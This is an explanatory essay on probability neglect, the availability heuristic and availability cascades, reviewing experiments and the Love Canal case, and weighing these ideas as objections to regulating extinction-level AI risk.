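# Probability neglect and availability cascades as objections to fear-driven AI regulation

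## The objection, the reply and the ideas they rest on

Probability neglect is the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and giving too little weight to how likely it is, especially when the outcome stirs strong emotion. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible as more people voice it, because people learn from one another and also protect their reputations. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the first idea in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He and the economist Timur Kuran had already described the second in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Along with Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, they made what can be called the technocratic critique. They argued that lay fear distorts the regulation of risk, and that cost-benefit analysis and experts insulated from public pressure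 should correct it. Their examples included hazardous waste dumps and nuclear power. The critique is now also applied to regulation meant to stop artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Critics of such regulation say that frightening stories are driving it. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accuse some opponents of AI of using fear appeals to push policymakers into extreme steps. The title of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) expresses a recent version of the objection. Defenders answer that policymakers can't be neglecting a probability if nobody knows what it is. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) points out that governments have often had to act on dangers they could only estimate, such as climate change and pandemics.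 But the lack of reliable estimates can also support the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such guesses give governments no basis for policy.

### Expected value and cost-benefit analysis

Claiming that someone gives a probability too little weight requires a view of how much weight it should get. The usual standard is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

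Sunstein describes a person who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900 and can pay $100 to remove it. The expected loss is $900 × 1/1,000, or 90 cents, so the protection isn't worth $100 on expected value alone. Buying it can still be rational, because some people dislike large losses enough to pay much more than the expected loss to avoid them. Economists call this risk aversion, and Sunstein allows for it. The problem arises if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $900. The person would then be paying the same price even though the risk is a hundred times smaller and the expected loss is less than a cent. Probability neglect would produce that pattern. The next section covers experiments on whether real people show it.

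By the same sum, the probability of the loss must exceed 100/900, or 1 in 9, to justify spending the $100. This threshold, above which a precaution is worth its cost, is the breakeven probability. If the precaution removes only half of the danger, the breakeven probability doubles. If the possible loss is $900 million instead of $900, it drops to 1 in 9 million.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the piece because he thought well-qualified commentators on AI were forgetting this. Price and the critics therefore both appeal to expected value, the critics to object that people ignore how small the probabilities are, and Price to object that people ignore how large the stakes are.

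Cost-benefit analysis is the same reasoning done on behalf of a society. An agency estimates what a rule would cost and what harm it would prevent, expresses both in money as far as it can, weights the harm by its probability, and adopts the rule if the benefits exceed the costs. The agency can draw on accident records for a familiar hazard, but it has none for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a second set of ideas applies to such cases.

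### Risk, uncertainty and the cases in between

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished two situations that people often confuse. Under risk, one can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. A roulette wheel is the standard example, and a life insurer's mortality table comes close. Under Knightian uncertainty, one can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. John Maynard Keynes's examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) repeats an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, could supply a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

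Many real problems fall between risk and uncertainty. Under bounded uncertainty, people know that a probability lies within a range but know nothing about where in the range it falls. If a chemical harms somewhere between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 of those exposed to it, and 10 million people are exposed, it will harm between 250 and 500 people. A narrow range, such as 1.99% to 2%, is risk for all practical purposes, while a wide one, such as 1% to 99%, is hardly better than no information. In the more extreme case of ignorance, people cannot even list the things that might go wrong.

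A standard view in economics denies that Knightian uncertainty exists, holding that a person can always form some subjective probability, even for a one-off event. Elster uses his Norway example to argue against this view, on the grounds that getting a number from an expert is easy and proves little, since the number may have no basis. Sunstein agrees with Knight that probabilities can be unavailable, for instance because an event is new and unrepeatable or because it depends on parts of a system that interact in ways no one can foresee.

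The classification affects whether a cost-benefit test can guide a regulator. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion, with no way to say which figure is likelier. The agency should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings at least $600 million in benefits, perhaps vastly more. In both cases the test gives a clear answer without exact probabilities. But it gives no answer when the harms could range from nothing to human extinction, the benefits could range from nothing to trillions of dollars, and the probabilities are all unknown.

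One way to choose when the probabilities are unknown is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein reasonably calls this arbitrary, since a person with no information has no more reason to pick equal odds than any others. Another way is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A later section covers that rule.

In a footnote to *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein limits his thesis to situations of risk and adds that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case." So Sunstein, who named the error, accepts that the same behavior might be sensible in such cases. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an AI catastrophe is one of them.

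### The availability heuristic

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) introduced it in *Availability*, a report of ten studies. In the best known, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that first place was twice as common. Words beginning with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. In a related version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

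The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, such as drama, recency or heavy news coverage. People buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then let it lapse as the memory fades. In research that Sunstein (2001) reviews in *The Laws of Fear*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues told people how many Americans die each year in motor accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. The participants guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes.

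A British study, *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* (2023), found a similar pattern: people overestimated rarer causes of avoidable death, such as infections and injuries, and underestimated heart disease and cancer. Its authors suggest news coverage as a possible explanation, citing American figures in which violent deaths make up under 3% of all deaths but more than two-thirds of the coverage of causes of death. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess toward the middle, which alone would lead them to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Cancer also doesn't fit the pattern well, since Slovic's American respondents had overestimated it.

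None of these examples is quite like an AI catastrophe, because each has a true answer that someone can look up. Tversky and Kahneman also considered events so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant. They suggested that people judge such an event by imagining scenarios, and think it likely if a compelling story comes to mind and close to impossible if none does. They thought many readers would have noticed that a film about an accidental nuclear war makes such a war feel more probable for a while. This part of the paper was informed speculation without an experiment to support it, but it allows that people could either overestimate or underestimate the probability of such events.

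They ended by saying that the true probability of a unique event may be unknowable, but the heuristics people use bias their judgments in knowable ways, so a psychologist might be able to tell that an estimate is too high or too low without knowing the right one. This complicates the defenders' reply. If so, critics can argue that fear has inflated people's estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe without knowing the true odds, but they do need evidence of whether the bias raises or lowers estimates in this case.

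Availability and probability neglect are different errors, though writers often confuse them. Someone misled by availability misjudges how likely a risk is, whereas someone who neglects probability may estimate it correctly but not take it into account.

### Dread, novelty and control

Slovic's other main finding is about which dangers people consider large. In 1978 he, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, along with their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Each respondent rated the items for either risk or benefit, then scored them on nine other scales, including how new the risk was, whether people took it on voluntarily, whether skill or care could avert it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

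Two factors explained most of the variation in the answers. The researchers called one dread risk, meaning that the danger is catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening at a gut level. They called the other unknown risk, meaning that the danger is new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Later studies found that lack of control was part of dread. The higher a hazard scores on these factors, the riskier people tend to think it is, and its actual death toll can matter much less. Slovic's own summary of the field, *Perception of Risk* (1987), presents such work as a help to officials, whose well-meant policies may fail if they don't understand how the public responds to hazards.

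Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with a more varied group of 83 Americans, recruited in 2013. The ranking of the 30 hazards had hardly changed. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and involuntariness and lack of control contributed more to dread. Although the researchers told participants to consider the risk of dying, nuclear power still ranked second only to handguns, ahead of smoking and motor vehicles. Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does.

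Sunstein more or less calls that a plain mistake, and he takes Slovic's results as support for following the scientific evidence over public opinion. Slovic himself sees in them a "rival rationality" that officials should respect. A narrower defense is that a respondent who rates nuclear power as very dangerous may be thinking of a possible meltdown, and last year's deaths are a poor measure of that danger.

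AI was not among the 30 items, but a disaster in which machines wiped out humanity would score near the top on almost all of these scales, because it would be new, involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal to everyone at once. The psychometric findings therefore predict that people who take the idea seriously will find it very frightening, whether its true probability is one in ten or one in a billion. Their fear is therefore not evidence for either figure.

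### What counts as extinction-level AI risk

Extinction-level AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, such as humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. An AI-assisted attack that killed millions would fall outside this definition because humanity could recover from it. The objection about fear of extinction does not apply to rules against job losses, biased software or misinformation.

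The definition is less precise than this suggests. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes could possibly be similar to extinction. He also treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For extinction the exposure is enormous, since on the widest view it includes every human life until the sun burns out. But the hazard is just "AI," a term Benthall considers far too vague for the purpose.

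The best-known claim about this risk is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, announced in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. According to a short preamble, which DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier.

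The sentence contains no probability and proposes no law, so people who put the odds at one in three or at one in a thousand could all sign it. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, later defended roughly that position: experts may disagree about the probability, but extinction would be so catastrophic that it requires special attention, if only to make sure that the probability is infinitesimal. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published on the website fast.ai the day after the statement, granted that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely to wipe out humanity, but questioned whether preventing this was among the world's most urgent problems.

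## What the experiments on probability neglect show

Sunstein describes probability neglect as a matter of degree. Large differences in probability often change what people do, but by much less than expected value would require, and strong emotion weakens the effect further. He concludes that people who respond this way will demand regulation of frightening dangers even when the odds of harm are tiny, and that governments may supply it.

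In practice, probability neglect is hard to tell apart from the availability heuristic. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay for flight insurance against losses from terrorism and against losses from any cause. People offered more for the terrorism policy, although the other policy also covers terrorism. The word "terrorism" may make an attack easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, which would be availability, or the image may stop people from considering likelihood at all, which would be neglect. Sunstein favors neglect but admits that it will often be hard to know which error people are making. Experimenters can separate the two by telling people the probability. Someone who knows that the chance is 1%, and believes it, doesn't need to estimate it from memorable examples, so a failure to respond to the figure is neglect.

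### Insensitivity without strong emotion

People respond weakly to differences among small probabilities even when nothing frightens them. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues that Sunstein cites, people offered the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They also offered roughly the same premium for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Based on expected value, they should have offered about a hundred times as much for the largest risk in each set as for the smallest.

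Each participant saw only one of these figures, which partly explains the insensitivity. Few people can judge a risk of 1 in 100,000 on its own, though most would know that it is worse than 1 in a million. But the insensitivity persists when people see several risks together. In a 1985 survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues, over 40% of respondents didn't change what they would pay for safety when the size of the risk changed greatly. Ten years later, Jones-Lee and colleagues found that people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, whereas the standard theory predicts that they would pay three times as much.

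People may neglect probability partly because they seldom think to ask about it. People deciding whether to buy a product warranty don't spontaneously mention the chance that the product will need repair, and people making hypothetical business decisions rarely ask for data on the odds.

Most of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and Sunstein acknowledges that markets may reflect probabilities better. Car prices, for example, reflect differences in the probability of serious harm in an accident. A minority of attentive buyers can move a price even if most buyers don't notice the difference, but it is less clear that a minority of attentive voters can correct a policy.

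### Electric shocks, arsenic and nuclear waste

The best-known evidence that emotion worsens probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked some people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to state the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20 instead. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment to avoid the $20 loss rose from $1 to $18, while the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

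The payments for the $20 penalty are fairly close to the expected losses, which are 20 cents and $19.80. A shock has no market price, but one can compare the two payments for avoiding it. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of the same shock should be worth about 10 cents, but the median payment was about 70 times that.

We can't tell from these figures which group made the mistake. The people facing a 1% chance may have offered too much, or the people facing a 99% chance too little. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, emphasize overreaction to small risks, but they acknowledge in a footnote that neglect also makes people respond too weakly when a danger is likely. Probability neglect therefore leads people to do too much about a frightening danger if the true odds are low, and too little if they are high.

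Sunstein ran an experiment with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He randomly divided them into four groups and asked the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful." Students chose among seven answers, from $0 to "$800 or more." Zeckhauser and Sunstein later reported a repeat with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives the average payment for each group, with the median in parentheses.

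| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain description | Chicago, gruesome description | Harvard, plain description | Harvard, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that the tenfold difference in risk would matter much less to students who read the gruesome description. At Chicago, the tenfold increase raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. The difference was not statistically significant, though Sunstein calls it highly suggestive. That seems generous, because the increases in dollars were $123 and $108, and most of the contrast comes from expressing them as percentages of different starting points. The Chicago data are better evidence of general insensitivity to probability,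 since a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the average payment across all the students.

The Harvard results fit the prediction much better. With the plain description, the payment was about four times as high for the larger risk. With the gruesome description, the average was nearly the same for both risks, and the median was lower for the larger one. But the four groups had only 13 to 20 students each. In the smallest group, one student switching from $0 to $800 would have moved the average by about $60.

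Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements from the ground. People reading about nuclear waste responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. When the risks from waste and radon were identical, people saw the waste as a greater threat and were more willing to act against it. Sunstein reports that outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Explaining how the risk compared with normal levels reduced the effect of outrage somewhat, but it was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold difference.

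The 4,000-fold figure is less damning than it sounds. Outrage could have as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk because outrage matters enormously, or because people barely respond to differences in risk, as the insurance results suggest. It is also not clear that outrage is a mistake. A company or a government imposes nuclear waste on the people who live near it, whereas nobody is to blame for radon. Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that people may want compensation for the outrage, in an amount that depends little on the probability of harm. If so, people who live near a waste site may be outraged even though they understand the odds well.

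People's feelings about a risk can also differ from how they act on it. In experiments that Sunstein cites, people waited for an electric shock while researchers measured their physical arousal. The strength of the coming shock affected their arousal, but its probability did not. In a related study of risky investments, the probability of losses affected the price people would pay but had little effect on how worried they reported feeling. People can therefore worry about a remote danger far more than its probability warrants and still make sensible decisions about it. To show that fear has distorted someone's judgment about a policy, a critic needs evidence about the person's choice as well as their fear.

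### How small risks come to count as zero

Probability neglect can produce indifference as well as panic. In insurance experiments by Gary McClelland and colleagues, people would pay little or nothing to insure against a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above it. Sunstein concludes that people tend to sort situations into safe and unsafe when they should be asking how likely harm is.

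In another study he cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. That is understandable for one trip, but over 40,000 trips the chance of death adds up to about 1 in 100. Governments have even less reason to treat small risks as zero, because they act for large populations. A 1 in 500,000 chance of death may not be worth one person's attention, but it amounts to about 400 deaths if 200 million people face it.

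People also value certainty for its own sake. They will pay much more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, although the reduction is the same. The arsenic questions were about removing a risk completely, which few regulations can guarantee. The students therefore probably offered more than they would have for an equal but partial reduction.

A vivid event can push a risk over the threshold without changing its odds. Sunstein quotes the sociologist Kai Erikson, who studied survivors of the Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia. Erikson thought people ordinarily share an illusion of safety, and disaster survivors who have lost it sometimes live in almost constant apprehension. Neither state of mind depends much on the chance of another flood.

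Liking a technology can also lead people to overlook its dangers. In what psychologists call the affect heuristic, people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their overall feeling about it. In *Risky therefore not beneficial*, Efendic (2021) replicated a well-known experiment on this heuristic in two studies. When people learned that a technology was riskier, they also judged it less beneficial, and when they learned that it was more beneficial, they judged it less risky. But a technology can easily be both very useful and very dangerous.

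### Replications and rival explanations

In the same 2001 paper as the shock experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome, asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Their idea was that probability matters less for a more emotional prize, so the kiss should lose less of its appeal than the money when both become unlikely. Klein and colleagues (2018) gave 7,218 people the same choice in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 psychological findings on large samples. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny effect in the opposite direction.

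That is strong evidence against the kiss result. It doesn't refute the shock result, which concerned a feared outcome and used prices instead of choices, but it is a good reason to want independent support for it. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) provided some in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, where the price people demanded for accepting a painful shock did not vary between a 1% chance and certainty. But their experiment had no comparison group facing a loss of money, so it can't show that people ignored the probability because the shock was emotional.

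Fear may not be the cause of probability neglect. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that money comes in numbers, which are easy to combine with probabilities. It is easy to work out 1% of $20 but hard to say what 1% of an electric shock would be. On this view, people are less sensitive to probability whenever an outcome isn't a number, whether or not it frightens them.

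Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested this in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*. They asked 82 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. Each student then made 44 choices between two drugs, each with some chance of causing a side effect, and 44 matching choices between gambles that could lose them money. The possible losses equaled what that student would pay to avoid the side effects. Suppose a student would pay 15 francs to avoid fever and 20 francs to avoid diarrhea. A choice between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of diarrhea would become a choice between a 15% chance of losing 15 francs and a 10% chance of losing 20.

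If the prices were accurate, students should have made the same choice both times. They did so in only 55% of cases, barely better than chance. Half the students saw their own prices printed beside the side effects. The gap was no smaller for them, which counts against the explanation based on numbers. Sensitivity to probability was also lower when the sums of money were more upsetting.

The same experiment bears on whether people ignore probabilities or merely distort them. Rottenstreich and Hsee had proposed distortion. They drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people multiply the value of an outcome not by its probability but by a decision weight. Suter and colleagues used this formula for the weight w of a probability p:

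w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A lower γ means less sensitivity to differences in probability, and a higher δ raises the weights overall. For the students who saw no prices beside the side effects, the average estimates were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72 for money, and γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58 for side effects. With these values, the formula gives a 1% chance of losing money a weight of about 0.15 and a 99% chance a weight of about 0.94. For side effects, the weights are about 0.54 and 0.96, so a 1% chance would count more than half as much as a 99% chance.

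Sunstein's idea suggests something more extreme, that people don't weigh the probability at all. The maximin rule works this way because it compares only the worst outcomes. (The paper calls it minimax, the usual name when the outcomes are losses.) Suter and colleagues tested which model best described each of these students. Prospect theory was best for 95% of them in the money gambles, and maximin for none. For the side effects, maximin was best for 31%, so a minority did neglect probability completely. Prospect theory was best for 29%, and neither model described the remaining 40% better than guessing.

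*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, by Philips, Pachur and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with 153 students in Belgium. About 61% appeared to ignore probability when choosing between side effects, whereas 81% to 89% followed expected value when choosing between losses of money. The rate of probability neglect may be higher here partly because the analysis allowed for only two strategies, apart from guessing. Hurrying the students didn't change how many of them ignored probability. This is evidence against the theory that strong feelings simply leave people too little mental capacity for calculation, and it suggests that giving people more time to think won't solve the problem. The researchers speculate that people may be trying to avoid regret.

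None of these students took the drugs. *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) used real outcomes. Sixty students in Geneva smelled eight unpleasant odors, including old socks and feces, and stated what they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles over odors and matching gambles over money, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. The 48 students who had put a price on enough of the odors to be included in the analysis picked the option with the better expected value in 77% of the money gambles and 69% of the odor gambles. The difference is in the direction Sunstein would expect, but it is modest.

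Other experiments with real outcomes have given mixed results. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave people real electric shocks and found that they weighed probabilities much as people in other studies do for money. von Helversen and colleagues note that this experiment included no money gambles for a direct comparison. Participants also got feedback after every choice, and the experience they gained may have weakened the effect. Overall, the research supports the claim that people respond less to probability when an outcome is unpleasant or frightening, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that most people stop considering probability.

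### Why it matters that the researchers stated the odds

Researchers could measure the error in the experiments on shocks, arsenic and side effects because they told people the probability. Two groups imagined the same shock and differed only in the percentage they read, so nearly equal payments meant that the percentage had little influence. But nobody can tell the public the true probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who wants to halt AI development may be ignoring the odds, or may have thought about them and concluded that they are one in ten, and support for a halt looks the same in both cases.

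A researcher could still ask people whether they would support the same restrictions if they thought the odds were a hundred times lower. That would test their consistency without requiring anyone to know the true odds. But an unchanged answer wouldn't prove neglect, because supporting a law is often a yes-or-no decision, unlike a payment, which can rise and fall with the risk. A consistent person will support a law at odds of 10% and at odds of 0.1% if both are above the breakeven probability.

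The economist W. Kip Viscusi ran an experiment that more closely resembles the situation with AI. He gave people conflicting information about a risk, some from industry and some from government. Sunstein reports that people gave more weight to the more alarming account, whichever source it came from. Viscusi could call this irrational because he wrote both accounts and could swap their sources. But when experts disagree about AI, a person who sides with the more worried ones may have good reasons for trusting them.

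## How availability cascades form and reach the law

The experiments on probability neglect tested people one at a time, but outside the laboratory, people learn about most dangers from each other. Limited attention can explain why a person gets a risk wrong, but not why, in several American scares, millions of people made the same mistake at about the same time. Kuran and Sunstein thought this happened because people learned about the risks from each other.

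Kuran and Sunstein speak of a cascade only when some people's alarm frightens others, whose reactions then frighten still more. If millions of people hear about a plane crash and each decides separately that flying is dangerous, they have all used the availability heuristic, but there is no cascade because they haven't influenced each other. A striking event usually sets off a cascade, which then grows both because people change what they believe and because they change what they are willing to say.

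### Learning from other people's alarm

An informational cascade occurs when people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Copying is often sensible. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a research survey, explains that people evolved to learn from others because others often have valuable information. It also describes an experiment in which a few people stared up at nothing and drew crowds who did the same.

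A simple version of the economic models that Kuran and Sunstein draw on shows how the process works. Suppose the residents of a town are wondering whether a waste dump is dangerous, and at the start danger and safety are equally likely. Each resident has one private piece of evidence, which is right two times in three. They announce their opinions in turn, and everyone hears the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them.

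The first resident's evidence points to danger, so she puts the probability of danger at 2/3 and raises the alarm. The second resident's evidence also points to danger. Each such piece of evidence doubles the odds, so he puts them at 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5, and raises the alarm too. The third resident's evidence points to safety, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. She still puts the probability of danger at 2/3, so she repeats the alarm.

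The fourth resident realizes that the third would have said "danger" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position she was in and will also repeat the alarm. Every later resident will do the same, even if everyone after the second has evidence of safety.

If the dump is safe, there is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two residents both have misleading evidence. Adding more people doesn't reduce this chance, according to lecture notes from Jackson State University (2015). There is a 4 in 9 chance that the first two residents are both right, which starts a cascade toward the truth. In the other 4 in 9 cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third resident starts afresh, so a cascade in either direction can still form. This assumes that anyone who finds the odds even goes by their own evidence. Correct cascades are therefore four times as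 likely as mistaken ones, so one cascade in five ends in error.

A resident who relied only on private evidence would be wrong one time in three, so joining the cascade is rational. But if all 500 residents had shared their evidence instead of their conclusions, they would almost certainly have found the right answer.

Such a consensus is fragile because so little evidence supports it. The lecture notes describe a line of students guessing a color, in which the first two say "blue" and everyone follows. If the 50th and 51st students show everyone that they saw red, the 52nd has two real pieces of evidence for each color, and the cascade ends.

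Real people are probably less careful than the fourth resident. In the model, the public evidence never gets stronger after the second announcement, but Kuran and Sunstein say that a claim seems more credible as more people appear to believe it. This can happen only if people treat repetition as new evidence. The availability heuristic would explain why they do, because a claim they hear often comes to mind easily and seems more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein say the heuristic is the only part of their theory that departs from economists' usual assumption that people behave rationally, and even this shortcut may be reasonable for someone with no time to study the evidence.

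### Doubts that go unspoken

In a reputational cascade, people go along with the dominant view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Suppose the third resident has a soil test that is right nine times in ten, and it indicates that the dump is safe. The test cuts the odds of danger from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If she published the result, the fourth resident would conclude that the dump is probably safe, because even private evidence of danger would raise his estimate only to about 47%, and the alarm would stop spreading. But she fears that her neighbors will call her heartless, so she keeps the result to herself and repeats the alarm. The fourth resident thinks she is sincere and repeats it too.

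The two kinds of cascade can therefore reinforce each other. As some doubters go quiet, the rest meet fewer people who share their doubts and begin to wonder what they have missed. Skeptics also have to justify themselves at length, which nobody asks of people who are alarmed. An official may even exaggerate her concern about a chemical spill before anyone has complained, to avoid looking weak on the environment later. In Solomon Asch's experiments, many people misjudged the length of a line when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, but such errors were much rarer when one other person disagreed with the group.

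People may also hide their doubts for public-spirited reasons. Sun (2013), in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades*, describes a city emergency manager who knew that looting is rare after disasters but took conspicuous precautions against it during Hurricane Gilbert so that residents would feel safe leaving their homes. That may have been good for the residents, but it probably also strengthened their belief that looting is common after disasters.

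### From public alarm to legislation

Availability entrepreneurs are the people and groups who try to start or steer these cascades. They can be activists, officials, journalists or companies. Kuran and Sunstein think that many, perhaps most, believe their own warnings, because they use the availability heuristic like everyone else and tend to have friends who share their fears.

In a common pattern, a group passes selected information to reporters and members of Congress. Congress holds hearings where the group testifies, the hearings produce more news coverage, and worried citizens write to and call Congress. A legislator with doubts then has a strong reason to keep quiet. Any resulting law may give the group new chances to raise the alarm.

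The outcome can depend more on whether a cascade starts than on the evidence. Kuran and Sunstein note that the French widely accept nuclear power while many Americans fear it, although the risks are the same.

They also describe the aftermath of the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumors of terrorism spread, and officials who seem to have doubted the rumors took them seriously in public because denials would have looked callous. A White House commission proposed extensive security measures within 45 days of its creation, at an estimated cost of $400 million a year to taxpayers and over $6 billion in all. None of the evidence indicated a bomb or a missile. The measures may even have caused deaths, because they made flying more expensive and inconvenient, and people who drive instead face a greater risk.

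Sun gives a clearer example of a false belief that did harm. After Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, officials and journalists described widespread murder, rape and looting. Nearly a month later, major news outlets retracted many of these reports. By then the mayor had moved 1,500 police officers from search and rescue to patrols against looters.

### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The site became a school and a playground, with more than 200 houses in the area. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The US Environmental Protection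 Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but said the levels were not threatening.

Lois Gibbs, a housewife who read about the danger in the local newspaper that June, became the leading availability entrepreneur. She went door to door with a petition, led the homeowners' association and planned a trip to the state capitol with two coffins to keep Love Canal in the news. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Other residents demanded to know why it was safe for them to stay. The governor, in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal at state expense, and President Carter declared a federal emergency.

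Scientists who re-examined the evidence began to suggest that people were exaggerating the danger, but the fear grew. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the press obtained it before other scientists had reviewed it. The governor's panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had little effect on events. In May, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

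Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites. The EPA had been working on such a law before Love Canal became famous, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that programs to improve diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less.

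They also questioned whether any contamination had occurred, and said no one had proven that it ever posed a significant risk to anyone. The first doubt looks wrong. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, report that investigators collected more than 800 air samples from 400 houses and that the levels of two industrial chemicals were highest in the homes nearest the landfill. According to *Love Canal*, published by Gibbs's organization, the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, state officials had also found an increase in reproductive problems among women in the 239 families living nearest the landfill.

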